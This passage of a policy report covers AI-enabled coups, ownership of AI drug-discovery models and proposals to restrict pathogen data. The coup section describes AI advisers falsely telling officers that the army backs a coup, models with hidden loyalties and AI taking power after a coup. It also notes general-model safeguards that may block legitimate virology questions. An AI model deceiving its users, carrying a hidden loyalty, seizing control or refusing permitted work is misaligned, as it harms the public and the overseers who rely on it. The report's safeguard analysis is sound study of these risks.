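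Armies also tend to adopt new technology slowly, and have good reasons to be careful with weapons that choose their own targets. As long as people operate most of the weapons, anyone plotting a coup needs those people to cooperate or at least not intervene. Forethought replies that a war, or fear of one, could push governments to deploy autonomous weapons before they had dealt with the risk of a coup. A government that expects an attack soon may give little weight to warnings about a hypothetical coup.

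Slow adoption of AI protects better against a coup if soldiers would actively resist one. If Singh is right, soldiers who dislike a coup may still join it once they think it is winning. AI could influence that judgement without operating any weapons. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers all rely on the same AI adviser during a crisis, and it falsely assures each of them that the rest of the army supports a coup. Officers who also get information from colleagues and other advisers would be harder to fool.

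### AI systems that refuse

Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models responded to requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. They therefore seem to treat some power grabs as worse than others, but they still helped with most requests to take power from a whole society.

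These figures are weak evidence of whether models would help with an actual coup, because the requests did not mention any method and the researchers sent each one only once, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Across the various requests that shifted power, the most cautious model refused about 35% and the least cautious about 1%. These differences may matter more, because a plotter who needs advice can try several models and may succeed if one agrees, whereas a plot that needs 500 people can fail because one of them refuses.

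Refusals can also protect an incumbent who is trying to seize power. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in details such as the country. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about foreign or fictional places. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The experiments cannot show whether Chinese regulation caused these patterns. But if citizens relied on such models, an incumbent who was dismantling checks on power would have less to fear from protests.

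Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law. This would help against a general who orders an obviously illegal attack on parliament, but less against a president who first changes the law or appoints friendly judges. Davidson suggests that a system could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its members acted in good faith, but the developer would then have to decide what good faith means.

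Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, worries that machines that always enforced the law might never allow a rebellion, however justified. He notes that the United States itself began with an illegal one. Davidson accepts that strict obedience to the law could prevent too much change. He adds that if California declared independence, an automated army's AI systems would have to respond in some way, and whoever trained them would already have influenced that response.

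### If the AI has aims of its own

A plotter also has to trust the AI. Filan argues that a company able to give a model a hidden loyalty should worry that the model has hidden aims of its own. An executive who already lives comfortably might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to an AI.

Davidson replies that the company may be planning to sell the model widely anyway, and so have already accepted that risk. It may also have tests it trusts. He concedes that a plotter would probably have to push the model into the armed forces faster than competitors' models, and that fear of losing control could discourage this. That fear would least deter the people who trust their AI most, whether or not their trust is justified.

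Forethought argues that a coup could happen even if the AI were untrustworthy, as long as the leader believed otherwise. The leader might take power and later lose it to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post about Forethought's report, explains that this is a particular danger because most people would oppose the coup, so the leader could not easily use people to watch over the AI. The risk that the AI is untrustworthy therefore gives plotters a reason to hesitate, but it also means that a successful coup could lead to the AI taking power, which would be even harder to reverse.

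Another participant wondered whether a human dictator might be a lesser evil than an AI takeover, because a coup could prevent the takeover by ending the race between developers. This assumes that the dictator can control the AI, which is in doubt. A coup in one country would also leave developers in other countries free to continue.

### Whether it would last

A small group that seized a government might not be able to keep it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. In Ghana, widespread dissatisfaction eventually led a military government to return power to a more democratic one. Davidson argues that this happened because the country could not function without the people who opposed the regime, a dependence that AI might end.

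Ending a ruler's dependence on other people would take far more automation than the coup itself. A small force might capture a capital in a day, but replacing farmers, nurses, electricians and tax collectors would take much longer, and the ruler would need people's cooperation in the meantime. Other countries might also intervene or refuse to supply chips. 80,000 Hours points out that even the most powerful government does not make all the world's important decisions, so a successful coup could still fall far short of extreme concentration of power. A coup in the leading AI country would be the most dangerous, because the new ruler might use that lead against other countries.

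Davidson guesses that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is about 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He reasons that two of the necessary steps might each have a probability of about 40%, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If each were 20%, the result would be 4%, and if each were 60%, it would be 36%. No historical record can show which is closest, so the estimate mainly shows that Davidson takes the danger seriously and does not expect a coup. He thinks the risk is higher in countries like China and Russia, where leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power.

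### Safeguards

Forethought proposes measures that would interrupt the argument at different steps:

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | AI systems obey one leader's unlawful orders | The law may be unclear, or the leader may change it |
| Independent audits | Hidden loyalties go unnoticed | Auditors may lack access or sufficiently good tools |
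| Shared access | A few people have much better AI than everyone else | More people could misuse dangerous abilities |
| Several suppliers | One compromised developer controls enough weapons for a coup | Other suppliers' systems may stand aside instead of resisting |

Rules on use would cover commanders as well as AI systems, because Forethought wants to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Each officer could control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would still have to give orders through human subordinates. Alternatively, using a large group of weapons could require approval from several people. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising.

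Forethought also wants developers to write such rules into government contracts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how strongly a government may resist a supplier's restrictions. A rule against unlawful orders is compatible with a contract for "any lawful use" only if someone other than the person giving the order can decide what is lawful.

Auditors would check a model for hidden loyalties before a government relied on it. Forethought recommends letting outside auditors examine the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code and records of its development. If the developer refused, its own staff could do the most detailed checks, though they might be afraid to accuse their chief executive. The developer's security measures would also need to cover its most senior people, who would have the most opportunity to tamper with a model. Audits are least dependable when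 one developer is far ahead, because others may not have AI good enough to check its work.

Forethought wants companies to make help with political strategy widely available, so that opposition parties and journalists can use it too. It would give hacking abilities first to the people who protect important systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It would restrict access to weapons design and have several parts of government oversee it. This approach would reduce exclusive access without giving every criminal the same tools. But trusted users protect democracy only if they are independent of one another, and giving access to ten agencies that all answer to the president would do little to restrain the president.

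Using several AI suppliers would prevent one hidden loyalty from spreading through an entire army. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could operate a robot while another's could shut it down. Dividing the robots among three companies would offer less protection, because a third of them might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The companies would also need to develop their models separately, or the same flaw could affect them all.

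A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought replies that removing some of them would require another party's consent, and that many people who would never plan a coup might still take an easy opportunity. It also hopes that powerful people will support limits on everyone because they can't be sure who would otherwise win. A commenter on LessWrong suggests that leaders who believe the warning might instead put their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that any coup would be theirs. Forethought proposes giving legislators from every major party information about AI companies' abilities and use of computing power. This would make such a plan harder to hide, but the legislators could act on the information only while they still had some power.

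## Who owns AI for drug discovery

Patents give drug companies temporary power over who gets a new medicine and at what price. Owning the best AI for designing medicines could add to that power, because the owner may find drugs that nobody else can.

### What the models predict

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into intricate shapes, and a drug has to fit into a pocket in the folded protein. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. A model that predicts the shape with the drug in place shows chemists which part of the drug to change.

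A molecule can fit a pocket and still hold on only weakly. Binding affinity is the strength of its hold. One common measure is the dissociation constant, K, which is the concentration at which a drug occupies half of a protein's binding sites. In the simplest case, at a concentration L:

share of sites occupied = L ÷ (L + K)

At a concentration of 100 units, a drug with a K of 10 occupies 100 ÷ 110, or about 91%, of the sites. A drug with a K of 1,000 occupies 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. Patients would need much more of the second drug, which makes side effects more likely.

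Chemists can choose from catalogues of trillions of possible molecules but can afford to make very few of them. The most trusted way to calculate affinity, or how strongly a drug binds to its target protein, is free-energy perturbation (FEP), which simulates the physical forces between the two. *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026) explains that FEP requires expert preparation, a good structure of the protein and many hours of computing per prediction. A company with a faster method that is just as accurate can spend less on failed experiments and may reach a patentable molecule before its competitors.

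### From AlphaFold 2 to IsoDDE

In 2020, Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind published the method and code and put predicted structures in a free database. Google's parent, Alphabet, set up the drug company Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on this work. More than 3 million researchers have used the database, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026).

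AlphaFold 2 was of limited use for designing drugs because DeepMind had not built it to predict how proteins interact with other molecules. DeepMind and Isomorphic then introduced AlphaFold 3, which could do that (Fortune, 2024). This time DeepMind held back the code until hundreds of scientists had signed a petition. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that companies are still not allowed to use AlphaFold 3 commercially.

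In February 2026 Isomorphic described its next system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), in a 27-page report with little detail about how it works, and did not release the system. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, has no plans to reveal the "secret sauce", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

Other companies can benefit from IsoDDE only by making a deal with Isomorphic, as Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis have done. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) describes a fourth deal, in which MSD supplies private data and money, Isomorphic designs the molecules, and MSD develops and sells any resulting cancer drug.

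### IsoDDE's results

Models like these do best on proteins similar to those in their training data. Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist who co-wrote the petition, told Science News that AlphaFold 2 memorises structures and uses them to predict similar ones. The Runs N' Poses benchmark therefore sorts its test cases by how closely they resemble known examples. Isomorphic emphasises its results on the least familiar group, where memorisation should help least.

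The table combines Isomorphic's results from *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* with Boltz-2's affinity scores from *Deep Learning for Protein-Ligand Binding*. Boltz-2 is an open model whose developers began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Test | IsoDDE | AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-2 | FEP+ (physics-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug position, least familiar cases | 50% correct | 23.3% | – | – |
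| Antibody attached to its target, 334 new cases | 39% highly accurate | 17% | 2% | – |
| Affinity, FEP+ 4 benchmark | 0.85 | – | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Affinity, OpenFE benchmark | 0.73 | – | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Affinity, CASP16 benchmark | 0.75 | – | 0.65 | – |

The affinity scores are correlations between prediction and measurement, where 1 is perfect. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for. On OpenFE, that share is about 53% (0.73²) for IsoDDE, 52% for the physics-based method and 38% for Boltz-2, so the first two are practically tied. IsoDDE clearly outperforms the physics-based method on FEP+ 4, but that benchmark covers only four proteins.

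Even a tie would be valuable, because IsoDDE is much faster and does not need an experimental structure. Its lead over Boltz-2 is large enough to matter to a chemist choosing which molecules to make.

But nobody outside Isomorphic and its partners can check any of this. AI4Science's *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* points out that researchers cannot submit even one test case to IsoDDE, and that Isomorphic had reported no laboratory tests of its predictions. Pandit and colleagues left IsoDDE out of their comparison because Isomorphic has not disclosed what IsoDDE was trained on. If the training data included private structures similar to the test cases, the "least familiar" group might have been more familiar than its label implies.

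Scientists who work on competing tools disagree about how much private data helped. Diego del Alamo of Takeda noted that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to get drug companies' structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, thinks public data would have been enough.

An open competitor that appeared in July 2026 partly supports Corso. Aureka AI Research's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes OpenDDE, a model trained on public data. OpenDDE got 70% of antibody cases right on the FoldBench benchmark, where Isomorphic reported about 76% for IsoDDE and 48% for AlphaFold 3. The teams may have run the test differently, but the open model seems to have closed most of the gap in five months.

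Most of OpenDDE's training used 400 chips, far fewer than a leading language model needs, so compute is much less of an obstacle in this field. But OpenDDE does not yet predict affinity, and nearly all its published tests concern antibodies, so it provides little evidence on whether public data is enough for the small molecules used in most pills.

### The structures drug companies keep

Public databases contain few examples of a protein with a drug attached. Robin Röhm, the chief executive of the Berlin company Apheris, told Science News that only about 2% of public protein structures are paired with drug-like molecules. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that about 10,600 of more than 240,000 structures, or about 4%, contain an approved or experimental drug. Apheris sells a way around the shortage, so it has reason to stress it.

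Drug companies have thousands more structures from decades of research, which they keep secret because a structure can reveal which protein a company is working on and what kind of molecule attaches to it.

In the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda found a way to train on one another's structures without seeing them. They started with OpenFold3, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 that Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University leads. The training works like this:

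1. Each company receives an identical copy of the model.
2. It trains its copy on its own structures, inside its own computer systems.
3. It sends Apheris the updated model weights but none of the structures.
4. Apheris combines the five sets of weights into one model.
5. Apheris sends that model back to the companies, and they repeat the process.

The simplest way to combine the weights is to average them. If training changes one weight from 0.50 to 0.52, 0.55, 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53 in the five copies, the combined model uses 0.53. The average reflects all five companies' data, and a competitor who sees only that number cannot tell which molecules produced it. Weights can still leak some information about training data, so Apheris tests the models with simulated attacks.

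The companies trained a shared model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. Apheris reports that the share of drug positions the model predicted correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The shared model also beat every version trained on one company's data alone, so even a large drug company gains by joining. As with IsoDDE, outsiders cannot repeat the test because the structures are private.

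The participating companies own the resulting weights. Human Progress, quoting an earlier report in *Nature*, says there were no plans to offer the model to anyone outside the consortium. Universities and small biotechnology companies can use the original OpenFold3 for free, even commercially, but not the version trained on the private structures.

Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies fund open models to avoid depending on Google. The federation also helps its members avoid that dependence, and it gives them bargaining power. Johnson & Johnson, for instance, works with Isomorphic but also has a share in a competing model. Companies too small to contribute thousands of structures don't get this leverage.

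In the next project, which may matter more, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are now training a shared model to predict binding affinity. Pandit and colleagues' results suggest how valuable the companies' records could be. The researchers' small model ignores three-dimensional structure and learns only from 1.7 million published affinity measurements, yet it roughly matched Boltz-2 on three benchmarks and beat it on a fourth. If past measurements matter that much, the companies with the most of them have an advantage that a better algorithm may not overcome.

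### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

IsoDDE and OpenFold3 predict molecular structures, while OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a language model that reads scientific papers, analyses genetic data and helps plan experiments. OpenAI launched it on 16 April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States only (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). It later began admitting organisations elsewhere, including the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the trial period and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October.

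OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the trial period, limited eligibility to organizations that did legitimate research with a clear public benefit, had controls against misuse by their own staff and named someone responsible for safety. These organizations could give access only to people with an approved need, and the person applying had to pass an identity check.

OpenAI runs a separate programme for defence against outbreaks and biological attacks. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of the model to universities, charities, small and medium-sized companies and others. Applicants must intend to share their results for "maximal public benefit". *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends access to selected US and allied government bodies, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which wants to develop vaccines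 within 100 days of a new threat.

### Biosecurity and business

OpenAI restricts access because a model that can help design a vaccine might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. This is a serious concern, and checking users addresses it more directly than charging high prices would. Limiting the pathogen data that developers can train on is another approach, though it could make a model less useful to vaccine researchers.

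The same rules also have commercial effects that aren't needed to address the concern. A large drug company already has compliance staff and secure computer systems, while a ten-person laboratory would have to hire the staff and build the systems. During the first months, an American company could apply but an equally careful Danish one could not. American customers may have been easier for OpenAI to check, but the restriction still gave them a head start over foreign competitors.

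GPT‑Rosalind's advantage over a general model looks small so far. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the updated model scores 27.5% on a test of medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, a general model. It scores 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics, and 63.2% against 55.8% on laboratory procedures. A researcher who is denied access to GPT‑Rosalind can still use GPT-5.5, which is almost as good on these tests. The loss could be greater for someone studying viruses if GPT-5.5's safeguards block legitimate questions.

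Isomorphic gave no biosecurity reason for keeping IsoDDE private when it announced the system. The secrecy protects its business, as secrecy often does in the drug industry. If Isomorphic or the federation's members cite safety as a reason to exclude others, they could show that safety is the real reason by giving access to vetted researchers, including competitors.

### How far AI-designed drugs have come

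No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Three were close to approval or in the last stage of trials:

| Drug | Disease | Position in November 2026 | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA decision due in early 2027 | Helped to assess more than 13,000 molecules, alongside physics-based simulation |
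| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 trial of about 320 patients began in September | Found the target protein and designed the molecule |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 patients | Improved an antibody |

The label "AI-designed" is doubtful for zasocitinib, the most advanced of the three. The research head of Nimbus, which discovered it in 2020, does not want to call it the first approved AI drug. The label fits rentosertib better, but the evidence that rentosertib works is still limited. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. Results from the larger trial are due in 2029.

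None of these drugs came from Isomorphic. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November but reported only preclinical results and had not yet tested a drug in people. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts its total funding at $7.7 billion. AiSeek reports that the company had hoped to start trials by the end of 2025, then delayed that goal by a year. The leaders began work on their drugs years earlier, so Isomorphic's lag does not show that IsoDDE is a poor tool, but having the best model has not yet given anyone control over a medicine.

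Clinical trials are likely to limit how quickly that changes. The tracker cites FDA figures according to which about 70% of drugs get through Phase 1, 33% through Phase 2 and 25% to 30% through Phase 3. The chance of passing all three is about:

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 0.064, or 6%

If better-designed molecules raised the Phase 1 rate to 90%, the overall chance would be only 8%. Raising the Phase 2 rate to 50% would bring it to about 10%. In Phase 2, researchers often learn that blocking a protein does little for the disease, however tightly the drug binds to the protein. Predicting how tightly a drug binds does not solve that problem. AI that modeled disease better might, and Isomorphic says it is working on such AI.

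### Prices, priorities and outbreaks

The price of a drug depends heavily on whether patients have an alternative. If open models are good enough, another company can design a different molecule for the same protein and compete. For example, Bristol Myers Squibb already sells a psoriasis drug that acts on the same protein as zasocitinib. A closed model would give its owner the most power over prices if it could find drugs for proteins for which everyone else had failed to find one. Isomorphic claims its largest lead in unfamiliar cases like these.

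Patents limit this power because they usually expire 20 years after filing. A company that files in 2027 and wins approval in 2037 has about ten years before cheap copies can appear, unless the patent is extended. But a secret model doesn't expire, so its owner could keep using it to find new drugs, each with a new patent. To keep that position, the owner would have to stay ahead of open models, which has been difficult so far.

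Open tools can already help to find promising molecules. Aspuru-Guzik's *Computational outputs for: Discovery of Nanomolar CDK2 Inhibitors Using Boltz-2* documents a project that used Boltz-2 to screen 10,000 possible molecules for a protein involved in cell division. The researchers made 57 compounds, some of which bound strongly. The task was relatively easy because chemists had already published thousands of molecules for that family of proteins. Public data is also growing, but slowly. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reports the release of 717 new structures with molecules attached, less than 4% of the number that the five companies used.

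The owners of closed models have more immediate power over research priorities. Isomorphic's programmes are in cancer and immune disease, where successful drugs earn a lot of money. A laboratory working on a parasite that mostly affects poor people cannot buy time on IsoDDE. Drug companies neglected such diseases long before AI, but when the best tools were published, as AlphaFold 2 was, a charity or university could use them on any disease it chose.

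For outbreaks, OpenAI's arrangement is more generous. CEPI has access to GPT-Rosalind, and the sharing requirement could make it harder for participants to keep useful discoveries to themselves. But OpenAI chooses the participants and does not promise rejected applicants a detailed explanation. Foreign users also depend on the US government, which showed in June, with Claude, that it was willing to cut off a model worldwide.

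A government facing an epidemic can often authorise other manufacturers to make a patented medicine. It has no comparable way to make a foreign company run a private model on a new virus. Governments could negotiate for this access in advance, when they have something to offer. For example, the UK's Sovereign AI Fund, an investor in Isomorphic, could ask for emergency access to IsoDDE in return for its money. Isomorphic's funding announcement does not mention any such agreement.

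## Proposals to restrict data on dangerous pathogens

OpenAI's checks on who uses GPT-Rosalind apply to a finished model. Some biosecurity researchers want to intervene earlier by controlling the data that biological models are trained on. Most data and models could then stay open, but somebody would have to decide who gets access to the rest.

### Why control data

A biological model needs code, computing power and data. Much of the code is public, and many of these models need relatively little computing power. Data from laboratory experiments is harder to get, because someone has to run the experiments and record the results consistently. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* explains that results also vary with the organism and the procedure. Records from different laboratories are therefore difficult to combine. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at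 Harvard University, reports that a small number of laboratories hold most of the data on pathogens' genes and what they do.

Scarce data is easier to control than code that anyone can copy. But the control has to come before publication, because a published dataset, like published model weights, cannot be taken back. The US government applied similar reasoning in January 2025, when it restricted exports of some advanced laboratory equipment, partly to keep rival countries from using it to produce data.

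Most existing rules cover lists of named pathogens and genetic sequences, according to the editorial *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*. Such lists are not designed to show what a model might learn from a large collection of records.

It is uncertain how much data controls would improve safety. CGSR (2026), the summary of a workshop on biosecurity, says that nobody has a good explanation for why armies and terrorists have almost never used biological weapons. If the main reason is that very few people want to, restricting data will prevent fewer attacks than if many people want to but lack the means. Even a small reduction in risk could be worthwhile, though, because a pandemic could kill millions.

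### What models lose without viral data

Developers of two biological models have tested the idea by leaving viruses out of the training data. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 did well on many tasks but badly on human viruses. Its predictions of how mutations would affect viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

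*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a protein model, also noticeably weakened it on virus-related tests. Others can partly undo such omissions after a model's release.

These results show that training data affects what a model can do with viruses, for good purposes as well as bad ones. A vaccine researcher who wants to know how a virus might change gets little help from a model trained without viral data. Omitting the data from a public model therefore makes more sense if qualified researchers can still use the data elsewhere.

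### Five levels of data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose to sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The idea had support before they published it in February 2026, since more than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists discussed safety rules for genetic engineering. In general terms, the levels are:

| Level | Kind of data | Condition of access |
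|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on the genes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of who uses the data |
| 2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity and accreditation |
| 3 | Traits that affect how dangerous a virus is to people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

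Data at the top two levels would stay in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system to which researchers send their code. Only results that pass a check can leave. OpenSAFELY, for example, lets researchers in England analyse health records without taking copies. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also stay inside the system.

The proposed rules would cover only newly created data. A scientist planning an experiment would classify the expected data before collecting any, ideally with a simple official tool. A committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. Researchers who request access to the data would also have a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal.

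Restricting only new data makes the scheme more practical, but it exempts existing data that has never been public. A company or laboratory with a private collection could keep using it under its own rules, while a newcomer producing similar data would face the scheme's restrictions.

The evidence is strongest for the lower levels. ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse without general viral data, which belongs to level 1, but the strictest controls would apply to laboratory measurements of what particular viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these measurements contribute most to dangerous abilities, and call for experiments to test this. If a model could learn the same things from general data, the levels would have to change, and restrictions might have to cover much more ordinary research.

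Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers would have less reason to worry about releasing model weights if the riskiest data were secure. If the levels work, restricting a small amount of data could therefore allow developers to share models more openly.

### Managed access to the tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats, published a companion approach in January 2026. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort the finished tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. Developers can also offer a tool through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model that stays on its host's computers. The host can then watch for misuse, so the checks on users can be lighter:

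| Risk level of the tool | Who can get the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Carter and Butchello's example of a level 1 tool is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. Much of the software for drug discovery could therefore stay open to everyone.

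To verify an "identifiable, legitimate" user, a developer would check an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Someone who has to give a reason would also provide an identity document or join a call, and show a link to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer would review plans and funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the work. Companies that sell synthetic DNA already make similar checks on their customers.

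The blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) calls the two proposals complementary, and they could operate together, but they would give power to different people. Bloomfield and colleagues want a law that binds every scientist, with a public body to write the rules. Carter and Butchello offer voluntary guidance for developers and leave decisions to the good-faith judgement of whoever runs the tool. Their approach can start sooner, but a company could use it to turn away a competitor and cite biosecurity as the reason. They ask for transparent and consistently applied criteria, which would make such misuse easier to detect.

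### Who would classify the data

Under the data proposal, Congress would have an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules. The board would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. It or its delegates would review the most worrying experiments and leave the rest to institutional or regional committees.

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed clear rules, deadlines and a neutral appeals body partly in response to the record of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds a great deal of research and oversees much of it. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or intended to block research the officials dislike, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

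The board's independence would depend on that of the people who appoint its members, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not say who they would be. A president who could dismiss board members might direct access towards favoured universities or companies. If Congress does not act, Bloomfield and colleagues want the NIH or similar agencies to write the first rules, even though they consider an NIH-only scheme undesirable. This fallback would restore, perhaps for years, the combination of funder and regulator that they want to avoid.

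Whoever runs the secure systems would gain some power too. Training a large model inside one takes a lot of computing power, which Bloomfield and colleagues suggest may require partnerships with the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could then host the data as well as supply the chips. Hardware that hides data even from a system's administrators might limit what the host could see, but it is expensive, and keeping data hidden throughout a research project is an unsolved problem.

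The hosts would also learn a lot about the researchers. Proposed security measures for the upper levels include tracking how users type and, for level 4, facial recognition. An API lets its host see what users ask. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would lead to funding cuts or intimidation. A government could use logs meant for catching bioterrorists to find scientists whose work it dislikes.

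### Researchers in poorer countries

Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at established, wealthy institutions. Carter and Butchello acknowledge this and say the bias is particularly strong against researchers in the Global South. A virologist at a new laboratory in Uganda might have no institutional email address, few publications and no grant from a funder that a reviewer in Boston recognises. None of that makes her dangerous, and she may be closer to the next outbreak than any of the researchers the reviewer approves.

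Carter and Butchello would let such applicants offer a reasonable explanation instead of the usual evidence. Some of their interviewees also wanted people, not automated systems, to judge applications, and wanted access to be free or cheap for all legitimate users. APIs could help as well, because a laboratory can use one without buying expensive hardware. But foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and using an API would leave them dependent on a host that can switch it off.

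The data proposal is less developed on this point. Bloomfield and colleagues base it on American institutions and want Congress to fund a secure platform so that small laboratories can comply, with fees covering part of the running costs. A foreign laboratory might have to apply to another country's board, pay its fees or wait for its own government to build something similar. Bloomfield and colleagues do say that the scheme can work in the long run only if all countries with major biological research adopt similar rules. Otherwise a laboratory could produce restricted data in a country without rules and publish it openly.

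Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, suggest that a better way to decide whom to trust is to start with those who can reduce the danger, including diagnostic laboratories, public health agencies and scientists in regions likely to suffer outbreaks. Trust would depend on role, competence and accountability, so a famous university would have no automatic advantage over a provincial hospital.

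### The first weeks of an outbreak

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but doubts that officials could apply the exception quickly enough. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March.

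An exception that depended on that declaration would have come two months after the first genome. Even the genome would probably have been level 1 data, and many early laboratory studies might have been level 3 or 4. An expert panel could have acted before March, but it would have had to judge the outbreak's severity before anyone knew it.

One solution would be to lift the restrictions automatically when a new virus starts to spread among people, and let the panel restore them for later data if the alarm proved false. Researchers would lose no time, but anything they published in the meantime would stay public. Governments would have to accept that risk in advance, because the data most useful to vaccine designers in a crisis may also be the most dangerous.

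### Abilities that outsiders cannot examine

A government or company that keeps pathogen data can still use it after public access is restricted. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* points out that US national laboratories such as Los Alamos can train AI on classified or sensitive datasets. A US military programme is already using AI to design possible treatments before a threat appears. China runs a national gene bank that combines biological data with a government-controlled platform for analysing it.

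This work may be purely defensive, but other countries cannot easily tell. Trump and colleagues warn that outsiders have trouble judging what a model can do if it was trained on private or state-controlled data. A rival government might assume the work is offensive and start a secret programme of its own. Bloomfield and colleagues want their rules to cover private companies as well as publicly funded scientists, but they do not discuss secret military research.

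Trump and colleagues propose conditions for a related form of secrecy, withholding a new biological model while others prepare for it. The developer would state which tested ability justified the delay and what had to happen before release, such as an update to the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Independent auditors and qualified institutions abroad would get access, and the public would later learn in general terms what had changed. They fear that without such conditions, withholding models would become "a private gatekeeping system dressed in the language of safety".

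Expiry dates would often make no sense for data restrictions, because information about a dangerous virus may stay dangerous for decades. Instead, the board could publish how many applications it accepted and rejected, by country and type of institution, and let outside inspectors examine models trained in the secure systems. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to revisit its rules regularly, and during these reviews it could use the figures to spot unfair exclusions.

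### What governments have adopted

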